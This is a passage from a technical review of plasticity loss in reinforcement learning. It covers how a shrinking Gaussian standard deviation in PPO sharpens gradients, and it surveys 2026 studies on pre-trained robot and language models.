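In a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, a typical action lies about σ away from the mean, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean is about 1/σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes 10 times larger and the curvature 100 times larger. Raising the mean by 0.05 then increases the probability density of an action one σ above the old mean by about 45%, which exceeds PPO's limit of 20%. At σ = 1, the same step increases it by about 5%.

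Grieco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the size of PPO's gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness of its loss landscape at least in proportion to 1/σ². They also proved that the Hessian's effective rank falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This bound on the rank can be very loose. In their robot-arm experiment, with seven joints and 24,576 samples per batch, it is 172,032, which may be more than the number of weights.

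The other two predictions were tested by training a simulated robot arm to reach target positions and resetting σ to its starting value every 500 rounds. The weights stayed the same at each reset, so any sudden change in the gradients or the sharpness came from σ. Over 30 runs, the gradient grew slightly faster than 1/σ and the sharpness grew at about 1/σ², as predicted.

When the ant experiment was repeated with 100 runs, σ collapsed along with the score in standard PPO. The L2 penalty, with or without continual backpropagation, kept σ larger. This may be because many PPO programs store the logarithm of σ as a trainable parameter, so a penalty that pulls the logarithm towards zero pulls σ towards 1.

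In the most informative test, Grieco and colleagues trained standard PPO without the weight penalty but forced σ to follow the path it had taken in agents trained with the penalty. The two groups had comparable scores. When they evaluated the final policies without random noise, the two groups did equally well, and continual backpropagation did 20% worse. They conclude that σ alone can fully explain why these remedies work.

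This is strong evidence that keeping σ large is enough to prevent the decline on the ant task. It is less clear that a small σ damages the network's ability to learn, because an ant with a small σ repeats almost the same movements and may never discover a better way to walk on a new floor.

Another of their experiments let σ shrink as in standard PPO but cut the learning rate in proportion to σ², to compensate for the sharper landscape. The collapse disappeared, but scores stayed at slightly over 2,000, against about 4,000 for the other methods. The remaining gap could come from poor exploration or from a learning rate that had become too low. Training saved ant networks on a probe task with a squared error, which does not depend on σ, would help to distinguish lost plasticity from these two causes.

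A final experiment also points to exploration. After training the robot arm, Grieco and colleagues locked one of its joints and continued training. Agents whose σ was reset to 1 solved the changed task within 100 rounds, while those that kept their small σ did much worse, even with a bonus for varied actions. Both groups started this further training with the same network weights, so the trained network had evidently kept enough plasticity to adapt. The advantage carried over to a real robot arm, but the researchers tested only one trained policy per method there, so the result shows little about how much training runs differ.

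The explanation cannot cover every PPO result, because agents with no σ also declined in Juliani and Ash's mazes, where they choose among four moves. A policy over discrete actions can also become overconfident by giving one action nearly all the probability, but Grieco and colleagues did not test that case.

### Large pre-trained models

A few studies from 2026 look at large models that first learn from huge datasets and then continue with reinforcement learning. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The models learned a series of tasks with a method that, like PPO, uses only fresh data. The original weights W₀ stayed frozen, and training changed only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices:

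$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The table shows average success rates over the training tasks, from three runs each. The middle column shows the condition closest to a fresh start for each task.

| Task set | One correction, trained on each task in turn | Separate added weights for each task | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Object | 93.2% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Long-horizon | 89.8% | 88.4% | 90.5% |

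Training one correction on each task in turn did at least as well as giving each task its own weights, so there is no sign of lost plasticity. The frozen weights may be part of the reason, since they keep most of the network unchanged however long training lasts. Dohare and colleagues would also expect little loss over a small number of tasks. In one of their image experiments, earlier training helped until the network had learned 40 classes and hurt only after that.

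Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Fails after SFT* that language models given too much supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers, often improved little in later reinforcement learning. Moving the weights back towards the original model and resetting selected neurons improved the results on mathematical and agentic tasks. These findings suggest lost plasticity, but a model that has learned to imitate one style of answer may also explore too little.

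In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), researchers trained a language model on one task and then another, and as a control also trained the original model directly on the second task. They report that plasticity held up better with a method that keeps the model's outputs closer to the original's than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Greater size alone may only delay plasticity loss, since *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that language models with more than 100 million parameters can lose plasticity during ordinary pre-training, without reinforcement learning.

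Plasticity may depend on the kind of experience as well as the amount. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical language models. In each pair, one model's rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards regardless of its own answers. In every pair, the model that controlled its rewards later learned a new task faster. The comparison within pairs shows that control over rewards affects later learning, but not whether the earlier training slowed either model's learning of the new task.
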